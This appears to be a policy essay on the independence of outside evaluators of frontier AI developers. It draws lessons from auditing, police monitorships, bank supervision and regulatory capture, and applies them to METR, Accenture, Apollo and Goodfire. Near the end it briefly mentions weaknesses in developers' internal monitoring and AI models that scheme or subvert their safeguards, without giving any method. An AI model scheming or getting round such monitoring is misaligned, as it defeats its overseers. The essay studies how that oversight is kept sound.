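Compulsory powers can also serve political ends. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's early focus on Anthropic's executives appeared to support this. The FTC also made demands of OpenAI, so the evidence of unequal treatment is thin so far. But the Justice Department's police cases changed direction with each president, and an FTC investigation could also change direction under a new one.

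### Employees who come forward

Subpoenas often fail because overseers don't know what to look for, and an employee can tell them. Oakland's police came under court oversight after a rookie reported his colleagues. Few people will come forward if they could lose their job for it, so some laws protect those who do.

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report internally. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent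 section, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. EU whistleblower protections now cover reports of AI Act breaches.

SB 53 protects employees only when they tell certain recipients, and METR is not one of them. This gap became important in October 2026.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

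OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, and it described a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published details of what any of them did.

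The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied any improper communication with METR, and denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their differing individual accounts. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. According to the letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material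 before sharing it.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right about Korbak, since a person can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still hand over a document the company meant to withhold. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules on secrets. But "established company procedures" are a fair standard only if the staff who deal with an evaluator know exactly what they may share, and OpenAI has not shown publicly that they did.

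Whoever is right, an employee who has watched METR's contact leave with a security guard may well decide to say less, and the letter described current staff as "afraid to speak". The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify cutting outside evaluators' access. That has not happened in the way they feared, as OpenAI announced a new pilot with METR the following month, but the company still controls which employees Apollo Research may speak to freely.

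SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak if his communication with METR was the reason. He also describes himself as doing work the company had assigned him, not as a whistleblower. A legislature could add approved outside evaluators to the list of people an employee may safely tell, but it would then have to decide who approves them.

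## Who appoints, pays and staffs the overseer

Whoever chooses or approves an overseer can favour a lenient one, and whoever pays it or can dismiss it can push it towards leniency later. Even an overseer free of these pressures can fail if it has too few skilled staff.

The table shows who chooses, pays and can dismiss five kinds of overseer.

| Overseer | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
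|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor in Gujarat | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring someone else next year |
| Financial auditor of a US listed company | A committee of the company's board | The company | The same committee |
| Corporate monitor | The company proposes candidates and prosecutors approve one | The company | Prosecutors |
| Police monitor under a consent decree | A judge, usually on the advice of the city and the Justice Department | The city | The judge |
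| Bank examiner | The supervising agency | Banks, through fees to the agency | The agency |

In all five cases the institution under scrutiny pays for its oversight, so the source of the money matters less than whether the institution can stop paying an overseer whose findings it dislikes. JPMorgan Chase's fees help fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but the bank can't pick its examiners or send one away. It could, however, leave the agency altogether by changing its type of licence, as Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, did in 2007, taking its fees to another federal supervisor.

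Politicians can also get rid of overseers, as Pittsburgh's mayor did when he replaced five of the seven members of the review board. A fixed term gives little protection if the people who appoint an overseer can cut it short. Members of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, have five-year terms, but the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the board's chairman in 2021 and asked his successor to leave in 2025, both times soon after a new president took office.

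### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the more heavily polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams need a new certificate every two years and can audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm can audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator can withdraw the certificate of an auditor who files false reports.

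Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

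An invented example shows why an auditor might lie. Suppose an audit team makes a profit of 10,000 rupees from each of ten plants, and four of the plants exceed the pollution limits. If the team tells the truth, those four will hire somebody else next year and the team will lose 40,000 rupees. If it lies, it risks losing its certificate and the whole 100,000. Lying is more profitable as long as the chance of losing the certificate is below 40%. In practice, nobody re-checked the readings, so the chance was probably tiny.

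Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these incentives at a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants, while the rest continued as before. In the reformed group, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it was required to use. They paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a small profit.

Staff from independent engineering colleges then re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

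Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the usual arrangement, without warning their auditors. This gave the researchers a second measurement of the same chimney or outflow pipe, taken by somebody who, unlike the auditor, had no reason to lie.

For dust and soot from chimneys, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% of plants above it. The auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the re-checks put only 19% there. Plants that spent just enough on clean-up to comply could also produce such a cluster, but it would then have appeared in the re-checks too. Even some very clean plants had audit readings close to the limit, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a plausible number than to measure. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors'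 readings falsely showed compliance.

In the reformed group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% but didn't disappear. Auditors still put 39% of dust and soot readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups during the same year and reported more honestly on the reformed plants, so the improvement can't be due to more honest firms joining the experiment.

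About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

This pattern probably arose because honest reports mainly worried the plants that had reason to expect a serious penalty. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

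The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and the estimate shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because other samples from those plants were also very dirty and the plants had a history of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked

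Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks as a package, and added the accuracy bonus a year later. Their 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The parts also depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even if a central fund paid them a flat fee. Random assignment without re-checks would leave auditors free to accept a bribe or skip the measurements. A higher fee alone might make lying more profitable.

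There is some indirect evidence on individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier overnight, so the bonus probably made auditors more honest. But this compares years rather than randomized groups, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

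The re-checks probably helped too. Late in the second year, audit firms whose work had just been re-checked reported more accurately on plants in the usual group, perhaps because they realised that somebody could now be checking those plants as well.

The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the engineering colleges might have started to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues also warn that other industries may need a different design. A financial auditor takes a long time to learn a client's books, for example, so a regulator might assign auditors for several years at a time. An evaluator that has to learn an AI developer's training systems has the same problem.

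### Audits of factories

Auditors also inspect factories on behalf of the brands that buy from them, looking for breaches of a code of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied how the choice of audit team affects the number of violations reported, using data from nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world (summarised in Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021).

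Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, which fits the Gujarat result. They also reported fewer when the team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier version of the work, described experienced and highly trained auditors, and teams that included women, as the most stringent.

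Nobody assigned these teams at random or re-checked their findings, so the study can't show how many violations each team missed. A returning team might find fewer problems partly because the factory had fixed the ones it reported last time. Such fixes less easily explain the results on training and experience, which suggest that changing who pays would not be enough if the auditors didn't know what to look for.

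### How monitors get their jobs and their fees

When a court approves a consent decree for a police department, the city and the Justice Department usually invite applications for the job of monitor, interview the candidates and recommend one or more to the judge. Baltimore's decree limited the monitoring team to $1.475 million a year, and Chicago's limited its team to $2.85 million.

Cities complain that monitors are expensive and have a conflict of interest, because a monitor who bills for each year of work also advises the judge on whether the work is finished. Oversight lasted twelve years in Los Angeles and thirteen in Seattle, which makes this complaint plausible, although slow reform would also explain long monitorships. Monitors may be tempted to find one more problem so that they keep getting paid. An auditor in Gujarat had the opposite incentive, because finding problems lost them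 clients.

In September 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland changed the Justice Department's policy on monitors for cities and states. New agreements would cap monitors' fees, and a lead monitor could no longer run several monitorships at once. Judges would review a monitor's performance before reappointing them, and after five years the court would hold a hearing on whether to end the oversight. These changes answered the complaints well because they addressed cost and incentives without making it easier for a city to remove its monitor.

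In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose John Ashcroft as corporate monitor of Zimmer, a maker of artificial joints that had settled allegations of paying kickbacks to surgeons. Ashcroft, a former attorney general, had been Christie's boss. Zimmer expected to pay Ashcroft's firm between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months' work. After a public outcry, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2008 to have a committee consider candidates for monitor and to get the deputy attorney general's approval.

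Currently, the company usually proposes three candidates, and prosecutors can reject all of them. A law firm that hopes for more of these jobs therefore has reason to please both sides. Future clients want a monitor who is easy to work with, while prosecutors want one who doesn't miss a second scandal.

Companies have little control over a monitor's bill once the work begins. Michael Bromwich, whom a judge appointed to monitor Apple, charged $1,100 an hour, and his first two weeks cost the company about $138,000. Apple could afford it, but a smaller company might struggle.

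The Justice Department's policy on corporate monitors has changed with each administration. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, withdrew earlier guidance that had discouraged prosecutors from requiring monitors. In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who ran the Criminal Division, told its prosecutors to require a monitor only if the benefits outweighed the cost and the burden on the business. His memo also capped hourly rates and required monitors to submit a budget for approval. That year the department ended some monitorships early, including those at Glencore, a commodities trader that had admitted to bribery.

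A government-approved budget seems a sensible reform, but the cap can be too low. Plants in Gujarat paid auditors less than proper measurements cost, and many auditors seem to have skipped the measurements. In the experiment, auditors received nearly double the usual fee, and re-checks gave them a reason to do the work properly.

### Too little money and too few people

Cities can weaken a review board without changing its legal powers by underfunding it. For *The Impact of Civilian Investigative Agency Resources*, Fairley (2024) collected data from 16 civilian agencies that investigate police misconduct and interviewed their managers. The agencies' budgets were very low compared with spending on the police. They had trouble recruiting and keeping experienced investigators, and few had direct access to the police records they needed. Staff shortages and slow access to records were the most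 common reasons for late investigations.

Fairley used to run Chicago's agency, so she sympathizes with managers who want more money, but the history is hard to dismiss. Washington, D.C., disbanded its original review board in 1995, when it had an unmanageable backlog. In 1973, Berkeley's commission became the first in the country with the power to investigate independently, but it later lost staff as its political and financial support faded.

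Some cities have tried to protect the overseer's budget by law, with disappointing results. In 1995 San Francisco's voters required one investigator for every 150 police officers, but the oversight agency's director still had to organise a letter-writing campaign to get the money. Chicago's 2016 ordinance guaranteed its new agency at least 1% of the police department's budget, not counting grants, yet the agency's pending cases rose from 1,017 in 2017 to 1,835 in 2020.

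Chicago's backlog doesn't prove that a guaranteed minimum is useless, because the city had also given the agency a new type of case, improper searches and seizures. Fairley worries more generally that officials come to treat the legal minimum as the maximum. A percentage also doesn't adjust to the number of complaints, and a trusted agency will attract more of them, possibly more than it can handle.

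In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied what happened when the federal supervisor of savings and loan associations, American lenders that mostly made home loans, lost staff. In 1983 the supervisor moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Many employees refused to move, and the region's lenders had much less supervision until the office rebuilt its staff.

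Lenders in the affected region grew faster and took on riskier loans than similar lenders elsewhere, and more of them later failed at great expense. Kandrac and Schlusche treat the move as a natural experiment because the lenders' condition had not caused it. The region also suffered when oil prices collapsed in 1986, which makes the failures harder to interpret than the earlier growth in risky lending. Still, these lenders had fewer people checking whether they followed the rules, and the rules had not become looser for them alone.

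### The auditors that AI developers will hire

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each AI developer will hire its own auditor, which is closer to the usual arrangement in Gujarat than to the reformed one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord contained four commitments but, as Stan notes, no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set the dates.

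By the end of December 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a plan for technical controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor that starts on time will begin work before the standards are due.

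The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. If that committee chose the auditor and only the committee could dismiss it, the arrangement would resemble the one for listed companies, where the managers under audit no longer hire the auditor. This would be an improvement, but the board would still work for the company. Duflo and colleagues mention a study of credit rating agencies that points to the remaining problem. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors, and the gap between their ratings was wider when the first agency had more business at stake.

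Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Compulsory audits are harder to abandon than voluntary ones, but compulsion alone did not make Gujarat's audits reliable. If developers can choose and replace their auditors, the Illinois law will need some equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks, such as a second team that repeats a sample of the tests on the same version of a model. Some proposals would also have governments license private auditors.

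### Accenture's money and METR's independence

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Accenture would test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, and that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation."

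Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company said when it announced this that the money should come from a pooled fund or government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Anthropic's own test of independence is that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture probably passes the financial part. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But Accenture's subsidiary Faculty is far smaller, and Anthropic could easily become its most important client. A finding that made Claude look unsafe could also be awkward for a firm that relies on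 Claude and helps other businesses adopt AI.

Anthropic deserves credit for stating the problem openly, but it could have gone further without waiting for a government. For example, it could have paid the same money into a fund controlled by outsiders, who would then choose the evaluators. The fund would have taken time to set up, and Anthropic wanted evaluators quickly. But it could have put an end date on the direct contract and promised to move to pooled funding.

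METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and it also has a small paid contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI developers, which excludes some of the people who worry most about AI risk and can best afford to give.

The policy removes the most obvious pressure on METR, but not all of it. AI developers give METR large amounts of free computing credit, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew its credits after a harsh report, METR would have to find money to replace them or do less work.

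Donors can have their own views too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many of its members rely on donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long given to work on catastrophic risks from AI. He also objects to the members' personal ties to the industry.

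Funding of this kind raises a different concern from Accenture's contract. A donor who fears a catastrophe has little reason to want a lenient report on Anthropic, but might prefer to fund research that takes such dangers seriously. METR's donors are a fairly broad group that includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which makes METR less dependent on any one outlook.

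A more serious problem is that Anthropic can dismiss METR. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR could tell the public if Anthropic ended the arrangement, but the embarrassment would restrain Anthropic much less than a law would.

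The complaint about staff is only partly justified. METR lists 25 technical staff, and only six METR employees work inside Anthropic, compared with about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012. But JPMorgan had around 260,000 employees, so METR's team is probably larger relative to the company it oversees. It is more worrying that the same 25 people must also cover OpenAI, investigate incidents and do METR's own research.

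A non-profit has difficulty hiring more people who can judge a training run, because these are the people developers most want to employ, and developers can offer them shares as well as a salary. METR can't match that, and its independence further limits whom it can hire. A former Anthropic researcher who still holds shares in the company would fail Anthropic's own test for an evaluator until they had sold the shares or given them away.

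## How overseers come to serve those they oversee

An evaluator who turns down an AI developer's job offer this year may want one next year, and may write a gentler report to keep that possibility open. That would be a form of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the institution it oversees. Capture rarely requires a bribe, and the people involved may not notice it.

### Routes to capture

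The best-known theory of capture is about money. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because it can keep out competitors and hold up prices, and that they get it by offering politicians votes and campaign money. Suppose a rule costs a million households $10 a year each and gives the $10 million to five companies. Each company gains $2 million a year, enough to pay several lobbyists, while hardly any household will spend time fighting over $10. Stigler was writing about whole industries, but a single auditor usually has a simpler material interest, such as keeping the client who pays the fee.

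The hope of a later job can influence overseers who have never taken money from the institution. A bank examiner who expects to earn far more at a bank may avoid making enemies there, even if nobody has mentioned a job.

Relying on the institution for information has a similar effect. An overseer that learns most of what it knows from the institution's staff needs them to keep talking, and they are more likely to if its reports are mild. It also tends to hear each fact together with the institution's explanation of it.

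Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to detect, because the overseer sincerely believes what it reports. James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, by people they admire and by people they know socially.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

An overseer that keeps agreeing with an institution may be captured, or the institution may be right. Suppose 90% of a company's safety claims are sound. An honest, competent overseer will agree with 90% of them, and a captured one with perhaps 99%. The honest overseer has a 59% chance of agreeing five times in a row and the captured one a 95% chance, so five agreements are weak evidence of capture. A single disagreement is stronger evidence of honesty, because the honest overseer is ten times as likely to disagree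 with any given claim. This only holds if the disagreement is a real setback for the company, since a captured overseer can always object to minor points.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a demanding test for claims of capture. The accuser should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused this shift. The test is fair for accusing a company of corrupting its regulator, but it would miss most cases where regulators come to share the industry's outlook, because nobody intends that to happen.

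Comparisons are more useful in practice. A second overseer can examine the same institution, as in Gujarat, where engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements. Researchers can also check whether an overseer is more lenient where it has more to gain. But leniency can have other causes, and so can delay, as when Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to act before the bank failed in 2023.

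### Evidence from inspectors and bank examiners

Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied inspectors of Australian nursing homes in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992). They found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness were three distinct forms of capture. The revolving door, or job moves between an industry and its regulator, explained little of the variation in capture. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depended mostly on the situation and that restricting job moves was the wrong general remedy. Their evidence relied heavily on what inspectors said about themselves, which is a weakness because people seldom describe themselves as captured.

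Many American banks hold a state licence, and a state agency and a federal one take turns examining them on a preset timetable. Both agencies rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners lowered ratings nearly twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

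The state examiners were clearly more lenient, but the researchers found no sign that hopes of a bank job were the reason. State agencies seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. A state official might reasonably worry about a town losing its main lender. But when a bank fails, the federal deposit insurance fund bears much of the cost, so the state benefits from leniency without bearing the full cost itself.

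Three of the same researchers studied job moves directly in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), using the published CVs of bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators earned jobs by going easy on banks. The researchers suggest that strict, complicated rules make banks willing to pay for people who understand them. This eases the worry that regulators trade leniency for jobs, but it gives them a reason to prefer complicated rules.

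Patent examiners do seem to favour prospective employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that US examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms that might. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The difference from bank regulators may arise because a regulator can impress employers by being strict and knowledgeable, whereas an examiner can do a firm an obvious favour by granting its patents.

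Even federal examiners can be deferential when they work inside a very large bank. After the 2008 crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report, based on interviews with about two dozen people, described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were slow to press their concerns, and staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

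Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner based at Goldman Sachs, later secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. She said the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper conflict-of-interest policy. The Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial. Neither Segarra's account nor Beim's interviews have a comparison group, so they are better evidence of how deference works than of how common it is.

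### Boeing's engineers

An overseer can also depend so heavily on the institution's expertise that it has trouble forming its own judgment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft in the United States but has never had enough engineers to check every part. For decades it has appointed people in the industry to make some findings on its behalf. Under a newer system, which covered Boeing from 2009, the company chose and managed these employees itself. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's programme, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45.

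Boeing's 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down. During development Boeing gave MCAS more control over the tail and extended it to low speeds, while letting a single sensor trigger it. Key FAA staff did not know how much the system had changed. Two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, in which the sensor gave false readings, killed 346 people.

A US House committee reported on the case in September 2020. It found that a Boeing employee with duties to the FAA knew that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with results the pilot considered catastrophic. The employee never told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

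With MCAS, the FAA needed Boeing to tell it which items had become risky. This weakens the usual defence of delegation, that the FAA keeps the risky items and hands over the routine ones. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, a sign of ordinary capture. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that made the FAA approve each company employee who does delegated work and banned companies from interfering with that work. The law kept delegation because the FAA had nobody to replace these employees.

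### Remedies

Rotation moves overseers on before they grow too close to the institutions they oversee. Klaus Abbink tested it in a 2004 laboratory experiment, *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy*, in which some participants could bribe others who played public officials. Bribes fell by almost half when the pairs changed every round instead of staying fixed. Bribery depends on trust, and strangers have little reason to trust each other. It is doubtful that rotation also weakens a shared outlook, because the next overseer may have the same training and friends. Rotation also loses what the departing overseer has learned.

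Cooling-off periods delay job moves. Since 2004, US law has made senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they have just supervised. This targets the conduct that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners. But skilled people may not apply for a job that limits their next one, and the CV study suggests that banking is worse off without them.

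Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy and may be the weakest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had a closer view, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough, so their guesses were less accurate than those of participants who weren't told. Professional readers may do better than the students in this experiment, but disclosure still leaves the conflict in place.

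Adding a second reviewer is the safeguard with the best evidence. The Gujarat re-checks were part of a package that greatly reduced false reports, and alternating bank exams between agencies exposed leniency that no single agency's ratings could have revealed. But the second reviewer must have access to the same evidence as the first and should not come from the same circle.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed going further in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under "tripartism", a public interest group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. Because the group could be captured too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the seat.

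The idea is mostly theory, but US workplace safety law comes close to it by letting a workers' representative accompany the inspector. David Weil found in *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) that unionised workplaces received more inspections, closer scrutiny and higher penalties. In a similar way, Cincinnati's separate settlement with community groups may have helped its police reforms last.

### The dispute over METR

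METR is exposed to all four routes in its work with Anthropic. It takes no money from the company but uses free computing credits, and developers would like to hire its staff. It also relies on Anthropic's researchers to explain their work, and many people at both organizations fear losing control of AI.

Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious objection. METR has disclosed that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of the developers' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit, or whose managers had, would normally count as conflicted. By that standard METR would probably have to step aside. Gyges resists the word "capture", arguing that METR was never independent.

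Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its funds from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

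METR's finances weaken much of this criticism. METR's *Updates* report commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A $10 million grant would be about a seventh of that, so METR could probably survive without it. The criticism of the free credits is still fair.

Concerns about social ties are harder to answer. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Its answer would be more complete if it also said when he and OpenAI began discussing the seat.

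AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are right about the expertise, and the FAA also had good reason to use Boeing's engineers, but a conflict of interest remains even when a shortage of independent experts explains it.

METR's published work is the best evidence that it has not been captured. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". In November it found that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. It has also found new weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI. A captured overseer would be unlikely to publish all of this, so Gyges's picture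 of evaluators spending the day with their friends seems exaggerated.

But METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in these reviews of automated research, and the record can't show what a less friendly evaluator would have asked. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost little compared with $71 million and would give outsiders better evidence than METR's word.

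### Conflict rules for AI evaluators

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its policy asks staff to write out every potential conflict in full, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good test, but METR applies it to itself. Bak-Coleman quotes the test in criticizing METR and argues that the ties between developers, donors and evaluators would fail it.

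The AI Evaluator Forum, to which METR belongs, has a common standard, AEF-1, that covers whether anyone working on an evaluation also currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that it doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

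While METR was assessing Anthropic's research speed, one of its evaluators was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist entry for simultaneous employment still said "No". METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. But disclosure is a poor remedy for a conflict this direct. A US federal official who works on a matter affecting a company while negotiating a job there can face prosecution. METR could adopt the same principle by taking people off an assessment on the day such talks begin.

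Other cases are milder. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and who is credited on GPT-4o's safety documentation, later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. Apollo Research takes a different approach to money, described in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It accepts market-rate pay from developers, never makes it depend on the results, and keeps staff with a financial interest off the work. But Apollo still might naturally go easy on OpenAI's training methods, because it earlier worked with the company on testing its training against scheming and must now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their safeguards.

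Goodfire has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, according to Bak-Coleman. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in *The Information* that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire may reasonably expect another such offer.

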